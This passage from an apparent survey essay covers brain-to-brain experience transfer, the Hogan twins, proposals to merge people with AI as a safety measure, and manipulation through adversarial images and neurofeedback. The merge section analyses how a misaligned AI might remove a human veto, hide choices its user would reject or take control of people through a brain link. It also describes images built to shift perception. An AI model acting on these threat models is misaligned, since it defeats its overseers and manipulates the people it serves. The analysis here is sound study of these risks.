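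Daniel Dennett's more radical reply is that if Mary really knew everything, nobody could fool her by showing her a blue banana, because she would already know what colours look like. If he is right, a complete enough description could replace the experience, but nobody has one anywhere near that complete.

The dispute matters more to physicalism than to transfer, since on every reply except Dennett's, Mary gains something from seeing red. Lewis's reply does suggest a test of success, which is whether the receiver can recognise the experience next time. It also raises the possibility of a device that gives someone the ability to recognise an experience without the experience itself.

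In a more relevant variant of the story, Marianna also grows up without colour, but then moves to a room with coloured furniture and abstract paintings, and no pictures of the sky. When she is shown red, blue, green and yellow slides, she knows what all four colours look like but can't tell which is the colour of the sky. Similarly, someone who received an experience through a neural interface would know what it was like for them, but would need further evidence that it was like that for the sender.

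### Do brains have a common format?

Even if the same brain activity always produces the same experience, it may be impossible to produce the same activity in two different brains. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that brains have no standard storage format. Each brain develops its own way of representing things based on the person's history, so thoughts couldn't be transferred directly from one brain to another.

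In *Super-cooperators*, Lupyan and Clark compare transferring an experience between brains to sending an email. An email arrives intact only because engineers agreed on how computers encode letters and pictures. Nobody has made such an agreement for brains, so if Bob's craving for truffle risotto were sent to Alice, it might make no sense in her brain, or perhaps even in Bob's own brain a year later.

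Lupyan and Clark argue that language helps to make people think alike, so the fact that people understand each other when they talk does not show that they would think alike without it. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, add that people who learn a language also learn compact ways of representing abstract things, such as exact numbers, that earlier generations worked out. A link that bypassed language would therefore still depend on concepts that people had acquired partly by talking.

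Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, draw on evidence that language and thought can operate separately. There may therefore be wordless thoughts to send, but the evidence doesn't show that two people's wordless thoughts have the same format. It can also be reconciled with the view that language shapes thought, because a person might learn the concept of a mortgage through language and later think about mortgages without words.

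Different people's brains work in partly similar ways. Zada and colleagues found similar brain responses to a story even among speakers of different languages. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) notes that what a decoder learns from some people often transfers to others and shortens the calibration each new person needs. But a device that recreated an experience would need far more detail than a decoder does.

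Two brains could also exchange content without a common format if a translator learned how each one worked. In 2014, Bostrom thought that building this translator would be about as hard as building human-level AI. That objection is weaker now, and recording and stimulating enough neurons looks like the harder part.

### Three ways to align two people's thoughts

Lupyan and Clark consider turning the sender's thoughts into a language such as English and transmitting the words. They think this could work but would be "a fancy form of texting". The receiver would learn about the sender's craving but not feel it.

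Lupyan and Clark also consider using a computer to convert brain activity into a universal code that any brain could use. Transferring an experience would require such a code. They see no reason to think this is possible for arbitrary thoughts, though they can imagine it working for general states, such as enthusiasm or indifference, and perhaps for mental images. That seems about right, since researchers have maps of the early visual areas but not of ideas.

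The remaining option is to agree in advance on what each signal means, as participants did in the brain-to-brain experiments, such as the one where two players defended a city from rockets in a game. Learning enough signals for ordinary conversation would amount to learning another language.

Lupyan and Clark are more hopeful about a channel that transfers no thoughts. Two people can carry a sofa round a corner without picturing it the same way, as long as each one's signals get the other to push or lift at the right time. If two children grew up with a link between their brains, they might learn to use it much as people learn to read body language. People do adapt to new signals. The NorthSense, a small device worn on the chest, vibrates when its wearer faces north, and users report that they soon just know which way home is. A brain link might similarly help two people work together, even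 if neither learned what the other's experiences were like.

### A chess position and a bereavement

The format problem is worst for experiences that depend on what someone has learned. Suppose a device recorded a grandmaster's brain activity as she sensed that a position was dangerous, then produced similar activity in a beginner. The beginner might feel uneasy about the king without knowing which piece to worry about. The grandmaster's unease comes with expectations about the next few moves, and these depend on connections between neurons that formed over thousands of games. Producing similar activity for a moment wouldn't give the beginner those connections.

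Lewis's account suggests a way to test whether anything useful had been transferred. The researchers would check whether the beginner recognised the same danger in new positions. Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters in much this way after teaching them with puzzles. Another grandmaster would probably do better than the beginner, because they would already have most of the right connections, but pointing to the weak square might be enough for them.

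Although nearly everyone has been sad, grief would be hard to transfer whole because it is about a particular person. Someone who received the feeling of grief for a brother without the memories of him might have a tight chest and an urge to cry, and might reasonably conclude that they were ill. They would learn what some of the sensations were like, but not what it is like to lose a brother.

If the griever sent the memories too, the receiver would seem to remember a childhood with someone they had never met. The more complete the transfer was, the less the receiver would be a separate person who understood the griever. The griever might also want to leave something out, since grief can include relief or resentment. Dingemanse (2017), in *Brain-to-brain interfaces and the role of language in distributing agency*, counts such selectivity among the crucial features of language.

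Plurality describes a hypothetical case in which two warring groups experience the pain of each other's bereaved families. This might make the loss harder to dismiss. But nobody could learn from the pain alone whose loss it was or who had caused it, so somebody would still have to explain.

### Hirstein's bridge

In *Mindmelding*, the philosopher William Hirstein (2008) proposes a way to share an experience without copying it. He argues that conscious perceptions are located mainly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain's outer layer. The prefrontal lobes, at the front, plan, check and decide, and he thinks this activity produces much of our sense of being a self. Large bundles of fibres connect the two regions. If one person's perceptions could reach another person's prefrontal lobes, he argues, the second person would experience them directly.

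To connect person A to person B, surgeons would:

1. Branch the bundles that run to A's prefrontal lobes, and lead the branches to B's.
2. Join each fibre to the one in the nearest equivalent position in B's brain.
3. Add the other connections that a brain needs to combine its activity into one conscious state, including some with the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals deep in the brain.
4. Give the brains time to adjust, and perhaps block signals from one person's prefrontal lobes so that A and B don't both try to control the same perceptions.

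B might then report that what A calls "red" is actually green. Hirstein insists that B would share A's perceptions themselves, not receive a copy. But B would share only part of A's conscious state, because "I cannot experience your entire conscious state without being you," he writes. In a *Book review* of Hirstein's later book on the subject, Kaj Sotala contrasts this with his and Harri Valpola's proposal to join two brains so thoroughly that they become a single mind, which would leave no second person to share with.

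Hirstein knew of no attempt to build such a bridge in people or animals. The format problem applies to the bridge, because fibres in equivalent positions may not carry equivalent signals, and B's prefrontal lobes have adapted over a lifetime to B's own perceptions. Hirstein expects the brain to be flexible enough to overcome this. A critic might also accept his account of the self but argue that the self affects how an experience feels. If A's attention makes the red more vivid, B may experience a different red. B's report would also be just as convincing if the bridge had produced a copy of A's experience.

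### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head. A thin band of tissue appears to connect one girl's thalamus to the other's. They are the closest real case to Hirstein's bridge and to the link from childhood that Lupyan and Clark imagine, but very little of the evidence comes from measurements.

*Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes a test on the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana when they were two. Their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes and flashed a strobe light into Tatiana's. Electrodes on Krista's scalp picked up a strong response that seemed to come from the visual area at the back of her brain. The test also worked when the girls swapped roles. Scalp electrodes are poor at locating activity, and the surgeon had not published the results. But a response anywhere in Krista's brain suggests that a signal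 reached it from Tatiana's, though it doesn't show that Krista saw a flash.

*A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) adds that, according to a television documentary, functional MRI showed that each girl's brain processes signals from one of the other girl's limbs. The documentary didn't specify whether these signals concerned feeling, movement or both.

Everything else comes from the family, journalists, film-makers and informal tests. Dominus saw the girls name toys that only the other could see, and point to where someone was touching the other's body. At other times they failed. When their neurologist gave Tatiana a toy turkey out of Krista's sight, Krista guessed "Robin?", which the neurologist thought was remarkably close. David Carmel, a neuroscientist, suggested that one girl might instead be picking up tiny movements that the other makes when she sees something familiar.

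Some of the stories contradict each other. In Dominus's article, Krista likes ketchup, and Tatiana tries to scrape it off her own tongue when she isn't eating any. In Cochrane's account, Tatiana likes it and Krista tries to stop her eating it. The twins also say that they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests testing this by asking them to agree silently on a number up to 1,000 and say it at the same moment. A better test would be to give one twin a randomly drawn number, since sisters who do everything together may well have the same favourite numbers.

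If the reports are accurate, the twins receive signals from each other's bodies, but they could be having either one experience or two matching ones. The philosopher Cochrane thinks no practical test can decide between these. Both girls might describe a pain identically because there is only one pain, or because each has her own. Different descriptions wouldn't settle it either, because two people could react differently to one shared sensation. After a sledging accident, for example, Krista said she had felt Tatiana's injury but that it hadn't hurt. In principle, if researchers could change how the pain felt to one girl but not to the other, there would have to be two pains, but nobody can yet control a brain that precisely.

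Cochrane argues that the twins probably share some experiences. Neuroscientists have found no central place where the brain assembles everything a person is conscious of. He infers that each part of an experience is located wherever the brain processes that part, and that further copies would serve little purpose. Much pain processing happens in or before the thalamus. If Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's arm by drawing on processing in Krista's brain, both girls have access to the same part of the pain.

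The main objection is that activity in the thalamus may become conscious only by interacting with the rest of the brain, and each twin has her own cortex. Cochrane replies that this interaction could make the pain conscious without containing a second copy of it. His reply is coherent, but it assumes that what an experience is like can be separated from the process that makes it conscious, which some theories deny. He concedes that sharing is impossible if consciousness consists entirely of combining information across a whole brain.

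His argument is also weaker for sight than for pain. The neurosurgeon thinks that visual signals split at the thalamus and travel to each girl's own visual cortex, which sounds more like two matching experiences. Because the girls' brains grew up connected, their success, if confirmed, would be weak evidence that connecting two adults would work.

Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment* (2025) reports Koch's prediction that two brains with enough connecting fibres would become one mind, and the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor's objection that the Hogan twins are still two people. The bridge between the twins' brains is thin, so it may fall short of Koch's threshold. Surgery that separates the two halves of a brain offers some support for Koch. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a patient who held up two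 fingers of her right hand to show how many seizures she had had, and then her left hand forced them down. If cutting connections can turn one mind into two, adding them might do the reverse, though philosophers disagree about whether these patients have two minds.

### What an AI system could add

An AI system that relayed one person's experience to another would act as a translator and wouldn't need experiences of its own. It would have to learn how each brain represents things and would probably have to guess whatever the recording left out, much as a language prior does. A translator trained on thousands of bereaved people might fill the gaps with typical grief, so that the receiver felt a convincing grief that was mostly other people's. This would be hard to check because neither person could compare the two experiences directly. The receiver could try to pick out the sender's experience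 from several others, but the men who designed their own artificial touches did little better than chance at recognising them weeks later.

An experience that nobody has had is easier to create in one respect, because there is no original to match. The system would only have to produce something new and ask the person about it. In Jackson's paper, a man called Fred sees a colour that nobody else can see. If brain activity determines experience, the right stimulation might show other people a colour like Fred's. The NorthSense may already give its wearers a modest new experience without directly stimulating the brain, though they may just be learning quickly to use the information it provides.

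An AI system could pass on its own experience only if it had any. Nagel wrote that robots might behave like people and experience nothing, but he allowed that anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences. He thought analysing the concept of experience couldn't settle which was true.

Some philosophers and scientists think experience depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. On this view an AI system could have experiences, although supporters disagree about which kind of organisation matters and whether any existing model has it. Others think experience depends on being alive, perhaps on having a body to maintain, and that a program has nothing equivalent. Koch favours a theory on which experience depends on the physical connections in the hardware, not on the software, so even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would experience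 next to nothing. Those who emphasise organisation still have to explain why processing information in a certain way should feel like anything, and those who emphasise biology or hardware still have to explain why experience requires a property that a machine could lack and yet behave identically.

Asking the system doesn't help much. A language model learns to talk about experience from human writing, so it could describe feelings it doesn't have. Its developers can also train it to deny having any, so a denial is no better as evidence.

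If a model had experiences, they might be further from ours than a bat's are. The model could perhaps describe their structure, such as which of its states were similar and which were opposites, as Nagel hoped to do for sonar. Transferring an experience whole would require a human brain to produce the same experience, and there may be no pattern of human brain activity that does. A person who felt something strange when connected to the system couldn't tell whether the feeling resembled anything the system had felt.

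## The proposal that people merge with AI

People who propose merging with AI want to join people and AI so closely that they act as one agent or have the same goals, partly in the hope that advanced AI won't then leave people behind or turn against them. They care less about shared experience than about shared interests, and a person could be closely connected to an AI system without feeling anything it feels. The proposals differ a lot, and some don't require a neural interface.

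### What merging could mean

The most modest proposal is a faster connection. Musk set it out in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017), a blog post for which Tim Urban interviewed him. He argues that people with phones are already cyborgs, because what matters is what they can do, not whether the device is inside the skull. An implant would replace the "tiny straw" through which they now communicate with their phones. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Kurzweil, who has long predicted that technology will let people transcend their biological limits, similarly wants to merge the smartphone with the brain.

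Musk also imagines AI becoming a layer of the user's own mind. Urban describes the brain as having two layers: the limbic system, which produces urges and emotions, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. AI would be a third. Hungry people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and in the same way, someone whose AI had solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves. This idea made sense to Urban one night, but by the next day he was again thinking that the AI would communicate with him, not be him.

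A person could instead become a component of an AI system. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the blogger niplav describes several ways to do this. The person might rate possible outcomes while the AI looks for ways to bring about the ones rated highest. They might do whichever part of the thinking is most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave the rest to the AI. Or they might have the power to override its actions.

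Sam Altman's version is mainly about people and AI sharing interests. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post quoted by The Debrief, he hoped for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He wrote that people could merge with AI through electrodes in the brain or by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, and in a later post, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he wrote that it "happens slowly".

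### What the companies say they are for

Neuralink says its mission is to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Merge Labs says its long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" to maximise people's ability, agency and experience.

OpenAI announced on 15 January 2026 that it was joining Merge Labs' first funding round. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the round totaled $252 million and that Bain Capital and Gabe Newell also invested. OpenAI says it invested because brain interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, and it plans to work with Merge Labs on AI models for scientific research. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs "in a personal capacity".

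None of these aims is to protect people from AI. Alex Blania, another co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that a device of this kind is "equally important as AGI itself" because it would make the technology meaningful to people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The safety argument comes mostly from what Musk and Altman said in 2017. The Nation (2026) contrasts Altman's earlier view, that merging is our best chance of surviving superintelligence, with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people".

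Altman may not want a two-way connection. According to R&D World, he said at a press dinner that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, then added, "Maybe I want read-only." A read-only connection would be enough for faster interaction but not for Musk's mental layer, since the AI's contributions have to reach the brain before they can feel like the user's own thoughts.

### The safety argument

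Put together from Musk's and Altman's remarks, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will far surpass people.
2. Separate agents come into conflict, and the weaker one loses.
3. Agents that have joined together don't come into conflict.
4. People can join with AI before it is too late.

The first premise used to attract the most scepticism. Fortune (2022) objected that the superintelligence Musk feared "remains science fiction". AI has improved so quickly since then that the premise is now the easiest of the four to accept.

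The second is too broad. Altman's explanation is that two species will fight if both want something that only one can have, such as being the dominant species. So the conflict comes from incompatible goals, and separateness alone isn't enough to cause it. Parents and small children are separate and extremely unequal, yet most parents don't use their advantage to get rid of their children. Musk asks how anyone could ensure that separate, vastly more intelligent AI systems don't have aims contrary to humanity's interests. One possible answer is to build separate systems with better aims.

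The third premise is the weakest. An AI system could feel like part of you and still have goals that you don't share. Even the Hogan twins, whose brains are physically connected, reportedly disagree about ketchup. Musk says that AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, but the cortex sometimes thwarts the limbic system, as when someone on a diet craves cake and arranges not to have any in the house. In Musk's analogy, AI could thwart people in the same way. niplav also doubts the comparison, because the limbic system isn't much like an agent that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals.

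A misaligned AI system might also have a reason to remove the human part. If the person it has merged with can veto any step of a project, and is likely to veto one that the project needs, the system is more likely to finish the project without them. Nearly any goal could give the system this reason if the person might obstruct it. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned, or isn't the kind of system that pursues its goals as far as it can. If the AI is already aligned, most of the problem has been solved without a merge.

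An AI system would have less reason to remove a person it needed for something it couldn't do itself. This protection would probably fade as the system improved. Competition could also push the person out, even if the AI were aligned and nobody were hostile to them. If a person spends an hour planning a job that the AI then carries out in one minute, making the AI ten times faster only cuts the total from 61 minutes to just over 60. A rival company that lets its AI do the planning too might finish in a few minutes.

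Altman's "one team" satisfies the third premise by definition, because he defines it as a team whose members all care about each other's well-being, and such members have little to fight over. Getting AI to care about people is the alignment problem, and calling the result a merge doesn't explain how to achieve it.

Musk's other argument depends less on each person and their AI working well together. He told Urban that he wants "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" to make decisions about the future collectively, so that no single person or AI system could easily dominate the rest. This is a reasonable argument for giving many people access to powerful AI, but they can get that access through a phone, without merging. The argument also assumes that the AI systems would fail independently. If a billion people merged with copies of the same model, a flaw in that model could affect all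 of them.

### How long a tenfold gain would last

Although Musk had built a company on the idea, niplav couldn't find a satisfying explanation of how merging would make AI safe. Most of the proposals seemed to offer only faster interaction. Someone with a keyboard can already rate an AI system's behaviour or study its internal activity, so niplav thought an implant would speed up existing methods without adding a new one.

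A keyboard can't pick up the brain's involuntary response to a robot's mistake, and Long's proposals for using brain data in training rely on signals like this. But there is little evidence so far that an AI system would learn more from such signals than from a well-designed rating scale.

For interaction itself, niplav points out that a faster connection helps only by a constant factor. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage is gone once the AI becomes twice as fast or as capable. The same reasoning works for larger gains. If the amount that people have to supervise keeps doubling, a tenfold gain lasts for n doublings, where:

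2ⁿ = 10, so n = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3

A tenfold gain would last about three years and four months with one doubling a year, or 20 months with a doubling every six months. A hundredfold gain would last only twice as long, and a thousandfold gain three times as long. Urban raised a similar worry with Musk, noting that computers would still think far faster than people. Musk replied that a large increase in bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but would be "directionally correct". He is right about the direction, but the increase wouldn't help much if computers keep getting faster.

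The calculation assumes that the need for supervision grows as fast as the AI's ability, which may be false. A good assistant needs less explanation than a poor one. Suppose that, after three doublings, an AI system makes eight times as many choices, but the share it needs to consult its user about falls to a quarter of what it was. The user's workload doubles, and a user who had become ten times faster would still finish it in a fifth of the original time.

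But the system has to judge correctly which choices to bring to its user, and a misaligned system might leave out exactly the ones the user would have rejected. Better AI therefore reduces the work of giving instructions more than the work of checking whether the system can be trusted, and the safety argument for merging is mostly about checking.

niplav, who is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, came away a little more favourable to brain interfaces than before, and tentatively raised their estimate of the value of this research by half. They still thought that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, was a better use of effort.

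### Is there enough time?

In *We have to Upgrade* (2023), the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb sees no good outcome from AI unless people become far more intelligent and also wiser, probably with the help of brain-computer interfaces. He argues that AGI seems inevitable, that people as they are now will lose control of it soon afterwards, and that keeping it aligned will be very hard. Even if he is wrong about control or alignment, he thinks people aren't wise enough for the technology they already have, and that awful people with obedient AI would do awful things on a larger scale. He suggests that people could perhaps become something like the amygdala (part of the limbic system) of a larger mind.

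McCaleb guessed that upgrading people would take about 15 years, but that people would keep control for only about six. He expected AGI in three or four years and the loss of control two or three years later. Counting from 2023, people would lose control around 2029 and the upgrade would arrive around 2038. He wanted more funding and status for brain-interface research so that the upgrade would come sooner, and hoped that slower AI progress might let people keep control for longer.

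One commenter thought there was essentially no chance of an upgrade within 15 years. They said that no method exists for making even chimpanzees much more intelligent, and that adapting one for people and getting it through ethical reviews and trials could take that long by itself. Another commenter had left a neuroscience PhD on intelligence enhancement as their estimate of the time until AGI shrank. They argued that the same effort would delay the loss of control more than it would speed up enhancement research.

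The record of implants since 2017 supports the commenters. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* reports Musk's prediction that healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027, and flatly predicts that this won't happen. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant on 28 January 2024, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine article with the same title as Altman's post. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026), which relies on a post on X, puts the total at 26 in June 2026, up from 21 in January. Neuralink thus added about one patient a month, and it recruits people with severe disabilities, not healthy volunteers.

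AI has advanced much faster over the same period. Musk told Urban that AI couldn't yet win at complex real-time strategy games. By 2024, StarCraft tournaments were slowing AI systems down to give human players a fair match. AI is also easier to update, because a company can give all its users an improved model in a day, whereas a better implant may require another operation for each person.

Non-surgical devices would avoid that problem, but they are at an earlier stage. Merge Labs wants to combine ultrasound with proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect. Core Memory points out that no existing gene therapy could spread such proteins widely enough through the brain. Merge Labs will begin with medical trials, and Blania expects the work to take "many years". Subsense, which Kurzweil has joined, wants to send magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose,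 but it is still experimenting on mice.

*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) gives a much more optimistic forecast. Bashkansky now works for Conduit, a company that trains AI models to turn non-invasive brain recordings into text. In her scenario for 2027, she wears a headband while she reads her AI agent's work, and the agent acts on her reactions without her putting them into words. By 2030, AI models read her encoded thoughts directly, including mental images. By 2035, a write channel into her brain makes the AI feel like "a sixth sense and another limb".

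Bashkansky's evidence is that the model's predictions get closer to the meaning of what people wrote as Conduit collects more data. The improvement is linear in the logarithm of the number of hours. This is encouraging, but it means that each equal gain takes more new data than the last. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours produces a certain gain, the next gain of the same size requires reaching 100,000 hours. Bashkansky adds that how superhuman 2035 looks will depend on how capable society decides to make its AI, and she suggests that society might choose to slow down. If merging depends on such a slowdown, it can't be the main protection against AI whose development continues without one.

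McCaleb's best reply is that AI could speed up the research. It probably will, but the AI that helps most will arrive close to the deadline. People would also have to trust it to design devices for their brains.

### Helping early instead of keeping up

Two years after niplav's post, Carl Shulman reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in a reply to McCaleb, *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023). He argues that the available enhancements wouldn't let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months. The AI half of a human-AI pair would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, until the pair was basically an AI system. He also doubts that an interface could make adults much more intelligent, because much of the variation in people's abilities comes from early brain development.

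Shulman sees little use for a brain interface as a direct way to align AI. He argues that people shouldn't give an advanced AI system they don't trust access to their brains, because it might take control of them. A system that is trying to help will understand people very well when they speak. He thinks the limit is how fast people think, which a better connection doesn't change.

This is a strong argument against connecting people to very advanced AI. It is less decisive for intermediate systems, which people trust with some things and not others. A read-only device would also be safer than one that can stimulate the brain, as niplav notes, although it could still help an AI system learn about human psychology.

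Shulman does see more limited benefits. Enhancement could help people make better decisions early on, while those decisions still matter. A group that successfully aligned the first AGI wouldn't have to match every later system, because the aligned AGI could help with those and develop more powerful forms of enhancement. Shulman thinks whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, would probably do more than any brain-computer interface.

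Enhanced researchers might make those early decisions. niplav lists several things an interface might improve, including long-term memory, the speed of looking up facts and the number of items someone can hold in mind at once, perhaps 11 instead of the usual seven. How much this would help depends on what slows researchers down. Only about 15 per cent of Licklider's "thinking" time was actual thinking, so removing the rest would have let him do almost seven times as much in a day (1/0.15). But an ordinary computer can now do most of that other work. An implant would have to improve the thinking itself, and nobody has shown that one can.

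The same device would help researchers trying to make AI more capable. niplav therefore expects no overall benefit if interfaces make everyone more intelligent without making them wiser. A company could avoid this problem by supplying only safety researchers at first. Merge Labs seems unlikely to do so, since it wants "as many people as possible" to be able to use its technology and one of its investors builds some of the most capable AI in the world.

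Shulman's most original suggestion is that brain interfaces might let the leaders of the United States and China verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AGI treaty. This requires only a read channel, and it could work at a few bits per minute. It is a better answer to niplav than any increase in speed because a keyboard can't do it.

Using a decoder to check whether a leader sincerely intends to keep an agreement would still be very difficult. Current decoders work best with cooperative users, and a leader who meant to cheat would have a strong reason to practise defeating the device. Each government would also suspect the other of tampering with it, so they would probably have to build and inspect it together. Even a leader who sincerely promised to stop a project might not know about a second one, or might change their mind a month later, so the two countries would still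 need to inspect each other's data centres.

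## Manipulation and mental privacy

Shulman warned that an untrusted AI system with access to someone's brain might take control of them. Manipulation, a milder form of the same danger, is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, whereas persuasion gives them something to judge, such as an argument or photographic evidence. Much influence is neither, as when rain keeps people at home.

A useful test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. A smoker who learns why the doctor showed them a diseased lung can still think it a good reason to quit, but "only two left" gives a shopper no reason to hurry once they know it was a lie. Consent also matters, because a patient who agrees to brain stimulation for depression has used their judgement, even if the treatment may relieve the depression without giving them reasons to feel better.

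The argument that non-linguistic channels are more dangerous than words has three premises:

1. People have practice in doubting words.
2. They have much less practice in doubting sensations, moods and images.
3. A system that also reads their reactions can keep adjusting its approach until it succeeds.

People get practice at doubting what they are told, though it doesn't make them very good at it, since most fraud still works through words. Wordless influence is plausibly harder to doubt. A listener can ask whether a sentence is true and who says so, but a vague unease about a politician makes no claim, and the person who feels it has no way to tell from the feeling itself where it came from. People do learn to doubt some wordless things, however. They know that hunger makes them irritable, and many have learned from edited photographs to distrust pictures.

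A proper test of the second premise would compare a wordless influence with a written message aimed at the same choice. The experiments with altered images don't make that comparison, so they can show that wordless influence is possible but not that it is worse.

### Pictures that shift people's choices

An adversarial image is one altered to make an image-recognition network misclassify it. The changes can be so slight that a person sees the same picture with a little noise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes also affect people. They designed changes that fooled ten networks at once, then showed the images to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

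People made more mistakes when the changes pushed the image towards the wrong answer than when the researchers added the same changes upside down. The upside-down changes were a control, since any noise makes a picture harder to recognise. In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog and have to call it a cat or a dog. Participants in this condition chose the targeted answer more often than chance.

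Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then used much smaller changes and gave people unlimited time. Each participant saw two versions of one photograph, of an omelette for example, and had to say which looked more like a cat. With the smallest changes, people chose the targeted version 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A neural network chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

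By Wolpaw's formula, 52 per cent accuracy with two options conveys about a thousandth of a bit. The effect is also limited to a question that the photograph gives people almost no basis for answering. Someone with a strong preference between two products would probably still follow it. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population. The same 2-point shift among a million undecided voters would move 20,000 of them. But the experiments concerned cats and omelettes, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether altered images can make a politician look more trustworthy.

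Earlier evidence was also weaker than it seemed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people's agreement with networks about adversarial images fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. Participants had apparently made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking two questions about the same pair of images. People's choices shifted with the question, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted image.

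Larger changes can have much larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used networks trained to resist slight alterations to alter images. Fooling such networks takes changes more meaningful to people. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from nine kinds of animal. About 90 per cent of their answers no longer matched the original animal.

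| Experiment | Change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Viewing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 32 | About 0.065 seconds | 4 to 9 more errors per 100 images |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest changes | Up to 2 | Unlimited | Targeted answer 52% of the time (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | About 20 on average | 0.2 seconds | Targeted answer 60% of the time (chance about 11%) |

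The average of 20 is calculated from the total change that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo allowed, assuming the usual scale for such networks. That is a substantial change, and it may not have fooled anyone. If a network adds enough frog-like features to a picture of a dog, a person who answers "frog" may be describing the new picture correctly. The case for manipulation is strongest when people can't see what has changed, but the effects are also smallest then.

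### Pictures designed for particular brain cells

Researchers have also used artificial neural networks to design images that activate chosen neurons. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo matched recordings from a middle stage of monkeys' visual processing to the units of an artificial network. They then searched for images that the network predicted would strongly activate particular neural sites. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the neurons responded about 40 per cent more strongly to these images than to natural ones. Bashivan hoped a similar method might eventually help treat depression.

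Those images looked like nothing in nature, so a viewer would have noticed them. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) instead made nearly imperceptible changes to ordinary photographs. In three monkeys, these changes shifted activity at a later stage of visual processing by 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction. A site's normal range is about four standard deviations. The unintended shift was less than half as large as the intended one. The team suggests that augmented-reality glasses could one day deliver such changes.

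Although the images enter through the eyes, designing them required surgery to place electrodes in the monkeys' brains. The researchers recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs before they could design images for a particular animal. They controlled about ten sites at a time in a region with roughly 10 million neurons. Each photograph also needed its own alteration, so the glasses would have to compute a new one almost every time the wearer's eyes moved.

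Nobody has tested whether these changes affect what a monkey perceives or does. People can hardly see them, which may mean that the brain can be in many different states while the viewer has the same experience. If so, a large shift in brain activity might have no effect on the viewer. Gaziv and Goulding's team also raises the possibility that the shift might affect areas involved in emotion or decisions while leaving vision almost untouched. That would be much closer to manipulation, but it is speculation. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes images designed to activate a computer model of the amygdala, which is a step towards testing this idea.

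### Adjusting until something works

The third premise depends on a loop in which a system tries something, measures the reaction and tries again. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built such a loop with an image generator. Ten people rated from 0 to 1 how happy or sad each picture made them feel, and the system used the ratings to choose the next pictures. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds.

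This shows that a system can find pictures people enjoy if they keep telling it what they like. It doesn't show a lasting change of mood, and the loop didn't use brain signals. Li and colleagues used EEG in a separate task, where the system tried to generate images resembling one the participant had memorised. Participants' ratings of the resemblance rose. However, the researchers excluded four of the ten participants from part of the analysis because of poor recordings, and they gave no numerical threshold for exclusion.

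The best evidence for the premise is older and comes from fMRI. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, changed how much people liked particular faces without telling them:

1. Participants rated 400 faces from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate these ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the brain.
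3. Over three days, participants looked at faces they had rated as neutral and tried to make a green disc bigger by controlling their brain activity "somehow". A bigger disc earned them more money.
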